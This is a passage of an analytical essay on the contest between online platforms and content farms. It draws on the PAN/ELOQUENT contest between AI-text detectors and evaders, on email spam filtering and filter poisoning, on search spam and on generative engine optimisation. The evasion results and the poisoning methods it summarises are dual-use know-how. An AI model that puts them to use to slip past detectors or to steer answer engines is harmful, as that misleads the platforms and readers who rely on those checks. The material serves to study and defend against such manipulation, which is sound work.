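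The difficulty remains even if the loss is quadratic and the opponent's response is linear, as in the polish example. The hard cases have many bars instead of one, and raising one bar can affect how much polish farms add elsewhere. Without limits on the bars, the platform would only have to solve a set of linear equations. But each bar has a minimum and a maximum, so the platform also has to work out which bars should be at their limits. Each bar can be at its minimum, at its maximum or in between, so 20 bars have about 3.5 billion combinations.

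Anagnostides and colleagues show that in the worst cases, any method that learns about the opponent by retraining needs exponentially many rounds, so a better retraining schedule wouldn't avoid the problem.

The planning approach can also be computationally hard. Hardt and colleagues showed that finding the best possible classifier in strategic classification can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Anagnostides and colleagues add that it can be hard to find even a classifier that no single small change would improve.

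These results concern the worst cases, and a platform's own problem may be much easier. People routinely find good solutions to many NP-hard scheduling problems, for example. A platform also doesn't need an exact stable point if it can keep missed farm videos and false positives low. But the result does rule out a general method that quickly finds a stable point for every platform and every opponent, however much the farms' responses vary.

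### A contest between detectors and evaders

Since 2024, researchers have run a version of this contest with AI-written text, which *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes as one between builders and breakers. Teams at PAN, a workshop series on text forensics, build detectors, while teams at ELOQUENT, a lab that evaluates language models, submit AI-written texts meant to pass as human.

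Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, report that the most successful evader fooled detectors at a rate of 0.049 in 2024 and 0.654 in 2025. The task changed between those years, so the thirteenfold increase may not reflect better evasion alone. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that detectors in 2024 received one human text and one AI text and had to pick out the human one. In 2025, they received one text at a time.

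Comparing two texts is easier than classifying one alone. If a detector gives an AI text a score of 0.4 and a human text a score of 0.1, it will correctly pick the second as human. But if it classifies the AI text alone with a threshold of 0.5, it will let the text pass.

The organisers' report on the 2025 contest, *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives a slightly lower average error rate on the best evader's texts, 0.626. The organisers had corrected a scoring mistake in an earlier draft, which may explain the difference. Only two of the ten sets of evaders' texts listed fooled detectors more than half the time on average. The best detector, which scored 0.989 overall, also did well on the evaders' texts. A large platform would presumably use something closer to the best detector than to the average one.

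Retraining worked very well against the methods from 2025. In their own experiments outside the contest, Galat and Rizoiu trained a detector on examples of these methods, and the winning method's success rate fell to 0.025 or less. The retrained detector recognised the disguised texts more easily than ordinary AI text, because the disguise had itself become a clue.

Galat and Rizoiu then developed new methods that got past the retrained detector. One of them fooled it about 80% of the time. They tried to fix this by adding around 1,000 human-written passages to the training data, but the rate rose to 85%. Detectors trained on other data caught most of these texts. Some texts that usually fooled those detectors never fooled the retrained one.

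This table compares three of the new methods. The last two columns, calculated from the results, show what would happen if a platform used the retrained detector with a typical one of the others.

| Method | Fooled the retrained detector | Fooled the other detectors | Platform picks one detector at random | Platform flags a text if either detector does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 19% | 52% | At most 19% |
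| B | 0% | 93% | 47% | 0% |
| C | 65% | At least 97% | At least 81% | At most 65% |

Against methods A and B, the contest resembles matching pennies. An evader who knows which detector the platform uses can get through at least 85% of the time, but if the platform picks a detector at random, this falls to about half. Flagging every text that either detector flags would be more effective, but it would also combine their false positives. An earlier version of the retrained detector already flagged up to 4% of human texts, far too many for a platform to remove automatically.

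Method C beat both kinds of detector, so variety alone isn't a complete defence. The experiment used texts from one language model on only 20 topics, and the researchers didn't report results for a detector retrained on the new methods. The 2025 results suggest such retraining might work, at least until the next set of methods appears.

Retraining helps only if defenders do it. Galat and Rizoiu had shown with their own detector that retraining could easily defeat the method that won the contest in 2025. Yet in the 2026 rankings they reproduce, an entry that seems to use that method still came third, so many of the contest's detectors had apparently not been trained on it.

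A detector that David Condrey's team entered in 2026 gives a rough idea of how quickly performance can decline. The same version scored 0.979 on the 2025 test and 0.891 on the 2026 test (Condrey, 2026, *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*). Some of the drop may come from the two tests using different types of writing rather than from better evasion. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) find in *EvoHarmBench* that fixed tests understate how often content-moderation models fail against opponents who adapt to feedback.

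Over its three years, the contest has behaved more like a high-ε response than a low-ε one. The evaders moved to kinds of text that the retrained detector had rarely or never seen, rather than making small changes to the methods that had stopped working. A detector that had nearly eliminated one method was still highly vulnerable to another.

But the evaders had an easier job than a content farm. They needed to submit only a few dozen texts, didn't have to attract readers, and lost no accounts or income when a detector caught them. The detectors also had to classify each text separately, so they couldn't use the upload patterns and links between accounts that help platforms find farms.

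## What does the history of email spam predict?

Email's history suggests that platforms can protect most users from content farms even if they never stop the farms from uploading. Spammers and filters have adapted to each other for more than twenty years. Most people now see little spam, but spammers still send billions of messages a day, and email providers must keep paying to block them. Unlike the evaders in the PAN contest, spammers had to make money, so their record shows which defences reduced their income.

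### From keywords to probabilities

Early filters looked for words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe". Spammers soon switched to spellings like "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe", according to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003). The filters also blocked legitimate messages, such as press releases, that used the listed words.

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules to detect spam. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his other mail, but the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules produced more false positives. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) proposed letting software learn which words indicate spam instead. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) credited two papers from 1998 that had tried this earlier.

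Graham's filter learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. For each word, it estimated the probability that a message containing that word was spam. It then combined the probabilities of the 15 most revealing words in a new message. For a message with only two words, whose probabilities are p and q, the combined probability is

pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

In Graham's mail, "sex" had a probability of 0.97 and "sexy" had 0.99. A message containing both, and no other evidence, therefore had a probability of

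0.9603 / (0.9603 + 0.0003) = 99.97%.

The formula treats the words as independent evidence, but "sex" and "sexy" probably appear together often, so 99.97% is too high. Even so, the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages in Graham's own mail and had no false positives.

Retraining also made some of the spammers' tricks counterproductive. Almost nobody writes "V1agra" in a legitimate message, so once the filter has seen a few examples, the misspelling is stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Filters could also differ from person to person. Graham often received messages about the programming language Lisp, which spam never mentioned, so his filter treated the word "Lisp" as very strong evidence that a message was legitimate.

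Graham predicted that if filters became good enough, "the spammers will actually stop sending it". He reasoned that a business has no incentive to send messages nobody sees.

### Padding with innocent words

Spammers could also add words that made a message look legitimate. If each added word has a spam probability of 0.01, Graham's formula gives these results for the two-word message:

| Innocent words added | Probability of spam |
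|---|---|
| 0 | 99.97% |
| 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.3% |

Graham's filter blocked messages that scored above 90%, so two well-chosen words would have been enough to get spam through. But it was hard for spammers to know which words to choose.

In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how difficult this was. They trained filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then counted how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. These are the results for a filter similar to Graham's:

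| How the spammer chooses words | Words added | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Doesn't work | 0 |
| Words common in online discussions | 898 | 0 |
| Words common in news articles but rare in spam | 112 | 0 |
| Words that pass a quick test against the filter | 59 | 3,083 |
| The best words from a thorough test | 29 | 61,982 |

Adding random words to spam made it look more like spam to filters, because so many spammers had already tried them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes common words as ineffective too, which is fair because a spammer would need hundreds of them. But feedback from the filter made adding words far more efficient. Sending 62,000 test messages is a lot of work to reach 1,000 people, but very little if the resulting word list gets 10 million messages through. Content farms get the same kind of feedback by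 posting variants and seeing which ones stay up.

Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, frequent retraining. Padding spam with words from a list had reduced the amount one filter blocked by 63% to 87%, depending on the list, and the amount blocked by a second filter, which was more accurate on ordinary spam, by more than 99%. After retraining on examples of padded spam, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. But the test reused the same word lists, so it doesn't show what would happen if the spammer found new ones. Lowd and Meek wrote that they could only hope filters would retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

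Attackers can also exploit retraining. A spammer can send messages that contain thousands of ordinary words. When users mark these messages as spam, the filter learns to treat ordinary words as evidence of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. In Nelson's experiments, an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a filter unusable, and one who knew enough about a particular legitimate email could keep it out of the inbox 90% of the time. A content farm could try something similar by imitating an honest competitor, so that each removal of the farm's videos trained the classifier to flag the competitor's.

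### Pictures and botnets

Around 2006, many spammers began putting their sales pitch in a picture, so text filters could scan only harmless filler text. Filter makers added software that could read text in images. Spammers responded with speckled backgrounds and wavy letters, and changed each copy slightly so that no two files matched.

Image spam had become much less common by 2008. Better filters were probably part of the reason, but images also took longer to send, and readers often had to type in the web address by hand. Images suited spammers promoting a cheap stock, since the reader only needed to remember its name, but they were a poor way to sell pills.

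Filtering email by sender had a more lasting effect than filtering it by content. Email providers shared blacklists of internet addresses that sent spam, so spammers began sending through botnets, which are networks of other people's computers infected with malicious software. *The economics of spam*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describes how spammers could also break into webmail accounts, because few providers would block all mail from Gmail or Yahoo, or hijack blocks of internet addresses. These methods all work, but they cost more than sending spam from an ordinary server.

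Large providers gained another advantage from their users' reports. Suppose a spammer sends 10 million copies of a message, one recipient in 1,000 reports it, and a provider needs 50 reports before it can safely block the rest. A provider that receives 30% of the copies gets its 50 reports after 50,000 messages, less than 2% of its share. A provider that receives 0.1% of the copies gets only about ten reports from the whole campaign, too few to safely block the message.

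In their working paper *The Economics of Spam*, Reiley and Rao (2012) say that such economies of scale helped concentrate email in the hands of a few providers. A small provider can buy filtering from a specialist, but then it depends on that specialist.

### One sale in twelve million

Until 2008, nobody outside the business had good figures on how often spam led to a sale. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured this in *Spamalytics* by infiltrating a botnet called Storm. They ran eight computers that passed instructions from Storm's operators to the infected machines that sent the spam. They changed some of those instructions so that the links in the spam led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites, which let them count visitors without sending additional spam.

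In 26 days, machines in the Storm botnet tried to send nearly 350 million messages advertising the researchers' imitation pharmacy. Only 28 visitors tried to buy something, or about one for every 12 million messages. Their orders would have been worth $2,731.88.

Filters stopped most of the messages. When the researchers added their own test accounts to the mailing lists, about 7 in every 100,000 pharmacy messages reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. Major blacklists also acted quickly. Of the infected machines they listed only after the machines began sending spam, half were listed within an hour and a half. But many smaller providers seemed to have no effective defences.

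Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had observed about 1.5% of Storm's activity. If the rest was similar, the pharmacy campaign earned around $7,000 a day, and could have earned about $3.5 million a year by running continuously at full speed. They warned against applying these rates to other campaigns. The revenue estimates are also very uncertain because they are based on 28 orders.

Spam-sending services reportedly charged a little under $80 per million messages, so sending 350 million would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times the value of the orders. The pharmacy would probably also have had to share its revenue with whoever sent the spam, which would have widened that gap. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves. They thought the margins might be thin enough for new defences to make spam unprofitable.

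Filters may therefore have driven out spammers who had to pay someone else for delivery, but not those who owned a botnet. Filters didn't reduce the volume of spam, because the remaining spammers could make up for a low success rate by sending more. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate that spammers were sending more than 120 billion messages a day.

### The cost to everyone else

Spammers make very little money compared with the costs they impose. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year. It puts the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants who used them at about $200 million, based partly on studies in which researchers had infiltrated botnets. Society lost about $100 for every $1 that spammers and merchants took in. In an earlier working paper, Rao and Reiley calculated that this ratio was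 three times as high as for car theft.

The comparison is rough because it sets American costs against worldwide revenue. Including other countries' costs would raise the ratio. Much of the cost also depends on the value placed on the time people spend deleting spam, and a small change in that value makes a large difference across billions of messages.

Spending on spam defence can be worthwhile even when it far exceeds what spammers earn. If a provider spends $1 million to stop spam that would have earned $100,000, it may still have saved its users several million dollars' worth of time. For the same reason, a platform shouldn't judge its defences against content farms only by how much they reduce the farms' income.

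### What happened when McColo went offline?

McColo was a Californian company whose servers controlled several major botnets. On November 11, 2008, after inquiries by the *Washington Post*, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. The infected computers kept running but stopped receiving instructions.

Google (2009) saw spam fall by 70%. Spamhaus, which maintains blacklists, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%, but notes that other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. The lowest figures probably came from companies that counted spam only after their blacklists had blocked most of it. A platform that counted only the farm videos its first filters had missed could similarly underestimate the effect of a large takedown.

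Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the shutdown, the provider could reject up to 900,000 messages on some days simply because they were addressed to people who didn't exist. Afterwards the number was about 50,000. Blacklists also caught a smaller share of the remaining spam. The shutdown had mostly removed spam that was easy to recognise, so the spam reaching customers' inboxes may have fallen proportionally less than the total sent to the provider.

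Google (2009) later reported that spam had returned to its old level by the second half of March 2009. If it recovered steadily over those four months, the shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of spam. That was a good result for disconnecting one company, but it was hard to repeat, presumably because spammers had learned not to depend on a single company. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered in less than a month after the shutdown of another host, 3FN, and in two days after the shutdown of a third, Real Host.

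Account sellers recovered quickly from a similar operation on Twitter. Researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers and used them to train a classifier, which helped Twitter find millions more. About one in 17,000 of the accounts it flagged was flagged by mistake. Immediately after the operation, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were already suspended on delivery, but two weeks later 50% were. If nearly all the accounts had worked before the operation, the price of a working account rose from about 4 cents to 40 cents, then fell to 8 cents. A platform would have to repeat such an operation regularly to keep the price high.

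### Three banks

Payment was harder for spammers to replace than servers or accounts. Several researchers who had studied Storm later traced the whole business behind spam, from the links in messages to the delivery of the goods. They looked at medicines and herbal remedies, counterfeit luxury goods, and pirated software. They bought items from the advertised sites with a different prepaid card for each purchase, then checked which bank had received the money.

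Only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases for which the researchers had payment records. When they weighted the results by how much spam advertised each product, three banks accounted for over 95% of the total, and one bank in Azerbaijan handled more than 60%.

The other parts of the business were much easier to replace:

| What the spammer loses | Typical replacement |
|---|---|
| Web address | Under $1 each in bulk |
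| Web server | From about $30 a month |
| Bank account that accepts card payments | Days or weeks of checks, plus setup fees and money held back as a deposit |

The researchers kept placing orders for four months. Many sellers changed banks, but nearly always to one already on the list, and only one new bank appeared. The researchers suggested that American card issuers could refuse certain payments to these banks. A few test purchases would identify a seller's new bank faster than the seller could find another one.

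Brand owners and card networks soon tried a version of this. Software and drug companies made test purchases and complained to the card networks, which pressed the banks to close the sellers' accounts. Several sellers of pirated software went out of business. Pharmacies tended to survive, but they paid more for payment processing and began screening customers to keep out test buyers, which must also have lost them some real sales.

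Closing a seller's bank account stops the seller from collecting money, however many messages get past the filters. In the earlier break-even model, this reduces r, the average earnings per upload, to zero until the seller finds another bank. But it works only against spam that leads to a card payment, because criminals who steal passwords or ask for cryptocurrency don't need a bank to process payments.

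### Making an identity worth keeping

Email was originally designed to let anyone put any address in the "From" line. A filter couldn't safely trust messages from a bank's address, because a spammer could use the same address. Three standards now address this problem:

- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** adds a digital signature to each message, which the recipient's provider checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
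- **DMARC** requires at least one of these checks to pass for the same domain that appears in the "From" line. It also lets the owner ask providers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

Authentication lets a provider connect each message to the domain's past behaviour, but it doesn't show that the message is honest. A spammer can buy a domain for less than a dollar and set up all three correctly. A domain with years of wanted mail becomes valuable, so its owner has a reason not to ruin it by sending spam. Providers can treat messages from a new domain with suspicion because it has no such history.

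In February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Gmail defines bulk senders as those who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Bulk senders must also make it easy to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints below 0.3% of the messages that reach an inbox. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for Outlook.com in May 2025.

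The Storm figures give a rough idea of why spammers can lose money on disposable domains. The pharmacy orders were worth about $7.86 per million messages, so a $1 domain would have to send about 127,000 messages to pay for itself. If a provider blocked it after 5,000, the spammer would have earned 4 cents. Most of Storm's messages never reached the inbox, so these figures understate what a spammer whose messages do get through would earn. A spammer who earned 100 times as much per message would make a profit on the same domain, even if it were blocked after 5,000 messages.

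Spammers can still break into an account with a good reputation, much as one Facebook spammer apparently took over a touring band's Page. The rules also create work for honest senders. A small charity that runs its own mail server may have its newsletter rejected because of a configuration error, and may struggle to reach anyone at Google who can help. Many such organisations pay a large company to send their mail instead, so even more email passes through large companies.

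### Email today

Spam made up about 47% of the world's email in 2024, down from more than 80% around 2010, according to the security company Kaspersky. Graham was therefore wrong that good filters would make spammers stop. It is hard to say how much of the fall came from filters and how much from botnet takedowns, payment pressure, or spammers moving to social media and text messages.

Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software. At that rate, someone sent 100 such messages a day would see about one every ten days. Google can't count the spam that neither its filters nor its users recognise, so the true figure is probably lower, but few people with a major provider now find email unusable because of spam.

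Language models have changed how spammers write, but they have had a less visible effect on what users receive. The email security company Barracuda and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago examined malicious and unwanted messages that Barracuda's systems had caught. They estimated that AI had written 51% of the spam by April 2025, compared with almost none before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. The share was only 14% for messages that impersonate an executive to obtain money.

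Barracuda's filters had caught all of these messages, so the study shows that AI-written spam is common, but not that it evades filters well. The messages that got through could contain a larger share of AI text. But filters also check the sender's reputation, the links and the pattern of sending, which better prose doesn't disguise. Spammers were making every message unique long before language models, so AI-generated text changed less for them than AI-generated video did for content farms.

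### How far does the analogy go?

If content farms follow the same course as email spam, they will keep uploading, users will see a small fraction of the uploads, and platforms will have to pay for defences permanently. Creators will depend heavily on a few large companies to judge who is trustworthy. Deezer already fits much of this pattern, since AI-generated tracks make up a far larger share of its uploads than of its streams.

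In some ways, platforms are better placed to stop abuse than email providers. Spammers make money when customers buy something, and email providers have no control over those payments. Many farms get their money directly from the platform, which can refuse to pay them, as Deezer does for fraudulent streams. YouTube doesn't need to persuade a bank to close a farm's account. It also issues its own accounts, so it could require a verified phone number or a waiting period before a channel earns anything, whereas anyone can set up an email server.

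This advantage doesn't extend to farms that earn money elsewhere, such as from sales commissions. Against those farms, the platform may have to work with payment companies and advertising networks, as the drug and software companies did.

Content farms are also harder to define than spam. Graham thought spammers would always be vulnerable because they had to deliver a sales pitch, which filters could learn to recognise. A farm's video doesn't have to sell anything, only keep people watching, which is also what honest creators want. Recipients mostly agree about what counts as spam, but many people enjoy videos that others call slop, so user reports are less reliable training data.

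Email providers gain almost nothing when someone reads a spam message, so they also lack the platforms' conflict of interest over popular content. Email's success against spam is therefore a better guide to how platforms will handle fake streams and scams than to how they will handle popular videos that are merely bad.

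## What does the history of search spam predict?

The history of search spam suggests a messier outcome than the history of email spam does. Google has repeatedly made one kind of low-quality page unprofitable, and operators have then returned with pages closer to ordinary publishing. If content farms follow the same course, platforms will remove the crudest ones but find it increasingly hard to say which of the remaining publishers are farms.

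Search engines can't measure usefulness directly, so they rely on signals that are easier to measure, which spammers then exploit. When engines counted the words on a page, spammers added thousands of keywords, often in a colour that made them invisible to readers. Some engines gave extra weight to words in web addresses, so spammers put keywords there too. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes a set of addresses that began with phrases like "buy-canon-rebel-300d-lens-case" and all led to the same machine. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target.

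### Links as a target

Links seemed harder to fake, because a spammer can't normally edit other people's websites. PageRank, Google's original ranking method, treats a link as a recommendation and gives more weight to recommendations from pages that score highly themselves. If pages q₁, q₂ and so on link to page p, its score is

r(p) = α × [r(q₁)/ω(q₁) + r(q₂)/ω(q₂) + …] + (1 − α)/N,

where ω(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. Each page divides its score among the pages it links to. Every page also gets a small fixed amount just for existing, and a spammer can exploit this by creating pages.

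Suppose the fixed amount every page gets is 1 point, and a university links to a camera guide and a message board. Each gets 0.85 × ½, or about 0.43 points, from the university in addition to its own 1. A spammer's camera shop that nobody links to has 1 point. The spammer then creates ten bogus pages that link only to the shop. Each passes on 0.85 points, so the shop's score rises to 9.5.

| Page | PageRank before the link farm | PageRank after | TrustRank |
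|---|---|---|---|
| University | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Camera guide | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| Message board | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| Spam shop | 1 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Each bogus page | – | 1 | 0 |

If the shop also links back to the ten bogus pages, the points circulate and its score reaches 34.

In TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed, a person checks a small set of pages, and only the ones that pass, called seeds, start with points. This trust then spreads along links, losing 15% at each step and splitting between the links on each page. In the last column of the table, where the university is the only seed, the spam shop gets nothing, and adding ten thousand more bogus pages wouldn't help it.

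The method relies on good pages rarely linking to bad ones, but spammers can obtain such links. If the spammer posts a link to the shop on the message board, the shop gets 0.36 points if that is the board's only link and 0.004 if the board has 100 links. Spammers also built "honey pots", pages with useful material such as copies of software manuals, to attract honest links and pass the resulting points on to spam. In a seven-page example from Gyöngyi and colleagues, a single link from a good page gives a spam page a score of 0.13, slightly more than one of the good pages gets. Another good page scores zero because no page links to it.

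Gyöngyi and his colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites indexed by AltaVista, an early search engine. After checking 1,250 candidates by hand, they kept 178 as seeds, all run by an identifiable institution or company. They then sorted the sites into 20 groups by score. Spam made up almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank group, but practically none in the top five TrustRank groups. Gyöngyi judged which sites were spam, which the researchers acknowledge could have biased the results. More than 13 million of the sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank couldn't tell the good ones among them from the bad.

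TrustRank makes links from reputable sites more valuable, which gives spammers a reason to buy such links or get them by deception or hacking. *Combating Web Spam* hints at this when it reports that many of the sites that looked like the best starting points for spreading trust were spammers' copies of the Open Directory, a human-edited catalogue of the web.

### Demand Media and Panda

The first companies that critics called content farms could attract search traffic without fake links. Demand Media, founded in 2006, produced articles to match what people typed into search engines. Its software estimated the advertising revenue an article on a topic such as planting tomatoes would earn over several years, and the company commissioned the article if the estimate was high enough. More than 7,000 freelancers produced 5,000 articles and videos a day for $10 to $20 each, according to the Los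 Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter*. Fortune (2010) described the strategy as pushing the cost of content below what advertisers would pay for it and then producing enormous amounts.

In February 2011, a month after Demand Media's shares began trading at a valuation of over $1 billion, Google released an update nicknamed Panda. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reported that Panda noticeably affected 11.8% of queries, at first only in the United States. Google had just released a browser extension that let people block sites from their results. Panda didn't use the extension's data, but it affected 84% of the several dozen sites that people blocked most. This was fairly good evidence that Panda matched users' preferences, though people who install such an extension probably care about low-quality results more than most.

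The first version of Google's Panda update did not demote the best-known content farm. Weintraub (2011), in *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?*, reported that Demand Media's main site, eHow, became slightly more visible in search results, while its rival Mahalo became less visible. In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language users worldwide and began using data on blocked sites in some cases. These new signals affected about 2% of American queries. This version did hurt eHow, whose visitors fell from 75.5 million in January to just under 57 million in July. Demand Media's share price fell from $24.57 in March to $5.62 in October.

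Demand Media responded much as Google would have wanted. It deleted thousands of redundant articles, required writers to know their subjects, and halved its spending on cheap how-to articles. Much of the harm fell on its freelancers. On one day in 2010 they could choose from 150,000 assignments, but by November 2011 some reported seeing 500 a day or fewer (Mangalindan, 2011, *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?*).

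Demand Media survived, and its revenue grew during 2011. But eHow's American audience kept shrinking, from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. The American Genius reports that the company's total revenue fell from $209.4 million in 2013 to $172.4 million in 2014. Its online marketplaces, which included the art sites Society6 and Saatchi Art, still grew.

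Panda worked partly because Demand Media had to pay its writers. Suppose an article cost $15, attracted 2,000 visits over its lifetime and earned a cent per visit, for a profit of $5. A 25% drop in visits, about what the company experienced, would eliminate the profit. If a language model wrote the article for a tenth of a cent, the same drop would reduce the profit from about $20 to about $15, and a single visit would cover the cost. An update as strong as Panda would therefore reduce a generative content farm's profits without giving it any reason to stop publishing.

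### Penguin

In April 2012, Google released an update, later known as Penguin, against sites that manipulated its signals more directly. It lowered the rankings of pages stuffed with keywords and sites with suspicious patterns of links. Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) shows a page of "spun" text, which software had rewritten until it barely made sense, with links unrelated to the subject. Penguin noticeably affected about 3.1% of English queries and 5% of Polish ones, because Polish had more spam.

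Google didn't reveal which signals it used, because that would have told spammers what to change. The secrecy also left honest site owners guessing why their traffic had fallen. YouTube made the opposite choice in July 2026, when it published detailed payment guidance.

Google (2020) reported that by 2019 its systems caught more than 90% of link spam, and more than 99% of visits from its results led to pages without spam. Google now handles 5 trillion searches a year, according to Search Engine Land's *Is Google really getting worse?*, so if each search led to one visit, a 1% spam rate would mean 50 billion visits to spam pages a year. The 99% figure also depends on what Google recognises as spam, and by 2019 many of the pages that irritated people were harder to classify.

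### A year of product reviews

Product reviews are an obvious target for spam because many contain affiliate links, which pay the site a commission when a reader clicks through and buys something. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked the results of 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They collected the top 20 results in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They got Google's results through Startpage, a privacy service that passes searches on to Google. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks a fixed collection of pages using a simple formula based on their words.

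| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Spam among the most common sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |

Only 2.35% of the pages in ChatNoir's collection had affiliate links, so even ChatNoir returned far more such pages than a random selection would, as expected for searches about what to buy. More surprisingly, ChatNoir was the crudest engine but showed the least spam. One likely reason is that nobody makes money by ranking highly on ChatNoir, so nobody tries to manipulate it. But it also found fewer reviews of any kind and searched a smaller, older collection.

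Bevendorff and colleagues expected to see search engines losing to spam, search engines winning, or spam leaving and returning as each side adjusted. They mostly saw the last of these. Several spam sites disappeared from Google's results within two weeks of an update, and some came back later. Affiliate links per page fell after updates and then slowly rose again. Some sites began as plausible review sites and later switched to mass-produced lists copied from Amazon. Others had probably been sold or hijacked.

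The recovery was incomplete. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, and Bing's most link-heavy pages had far fewer links by August 2023 than in February. But over the same period, the wording of pages on all three engines became more repetitive, which the researchers take as a sign that quality fell.

The evidence for the temporary effect is suggestive but imprecise. Google's largest improvement followed two updates in the two-month gap between the first and second collections, so only one measurement predates them. Affiliate links are also an imperfect sign of low quality, because a site that buys and tests every product may depend on them as much as a content farm does.

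A Google spokesperson told Confino (2024), in *It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen*, that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and didn't reflect search quality in general. That is a fair criticism of the newspaper headlines but a weak defence, because the researchers chose reviews as a type of content where money creates a strong incentive to cheat. The study does support the spokesperson's other claims, that Google had improved during the year and outperformed its competitors.

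Confino reports that during 2023 Google began ranking forum posts and other material from ordinary users more highly, on the theory that real people give honest advice. According to Lily Ray, a search consultant, spammers then put their links on Reddit, LinkedIn and even in Google Docs.

### Borrowed reputations

Google's March 2024 policy on scaled content abuse covers human-written pages partly because they had become hard to tell from automated ones, according to *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024). A rule against automation wouldn't have applied to the sites Panda targeted, which used human writers, and by 2024 enforcing such a rule would have required Google to prove how each page was made.

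Two other new policies dealt with spammers who exploit a reputation they didn't build. "Expired domain abuse" means buying an abandoned domain, such as a medical site's, and using it to promote casinos. "Site reputation abuse" means publishing on someone else's trusted site, as when a lender's reviews of payday loans appear on an educational website. TrustRank had the same weakness twenty years earlier, because spammers could get trust from sites that had earned it.

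Google had predicted that the March changes, together with its work since 2022, would reduce "low-quality, unoriginal content" in results by 40%. In April it raised the figure to 45%. That figure includes the effect of the earlier work, and Google gave no starting level or method, so outsiders can't tell how much low-quality content remains. A 45% cut would leave 5.5% of results low-quality if the starting level was 10%, but 22% if it was 40%.

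Google has continued to release spam updates. CopilotPost's *Decoding Google's Latest Spam Update* (2026) reports that a March 2026 update seemed to practitioners to tighten enforcement of existing rules rather than add new ones. Practitioners' first impressions of an update are often wrong, however. Montti's *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* (2026) reports that AI-generated spam is becoming harder to catch and that filters based on page content may no longer be enough.

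Google's 45% doesn't separate AI-written pages from others, and Bevendorff and colleagues finished collecting results less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Repeating their study with a modern text detector would show how many of the pages are AI-written, but not how many are bad. Each of their collections contained about 128,000 different pages, which would cost about $3,500 to check at GPT-6.1 Sol's price of $27 per 1,000 documents.

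### Competing for citations

Many people now read an AI-generated answer instead of a list of links, so publishers have started trying to get AI systems to cite them, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. They already have a metric to optimise. Dekel and colleagues note that researchers commonly measure success with a metric proposed in 2024, which is based on a citation's position in the answer and the text it supports.

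In a July 2026 study, Dekel and colleagues examine when this competition would settle. In their model, each publisher starts with a document and can move it closer to whatever the system cites, but faces a penalty that grows with the distance from the original. The system writes its answer by blending the most relevant documents with its own knowledge, then divides credit between the publishers according to how close each document is to the answer. Unlike in ordinary search, the publishers' documents help shape the answer they are scored against.

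If the document closest to the answer gets all the credit, the competition may never settle. In a simplified example with a fixed answer, a citation is worth $1 and each step towards the answer costs 10 cents. Two publishers overtake each other one step at a time until one has taken nine steps. Overtaking that publisher would take ten steps and cost the full $1, so the other restores its original document. The leader then needs only one step to stay ahead, so it drops back to save money, and the cycle repeats.

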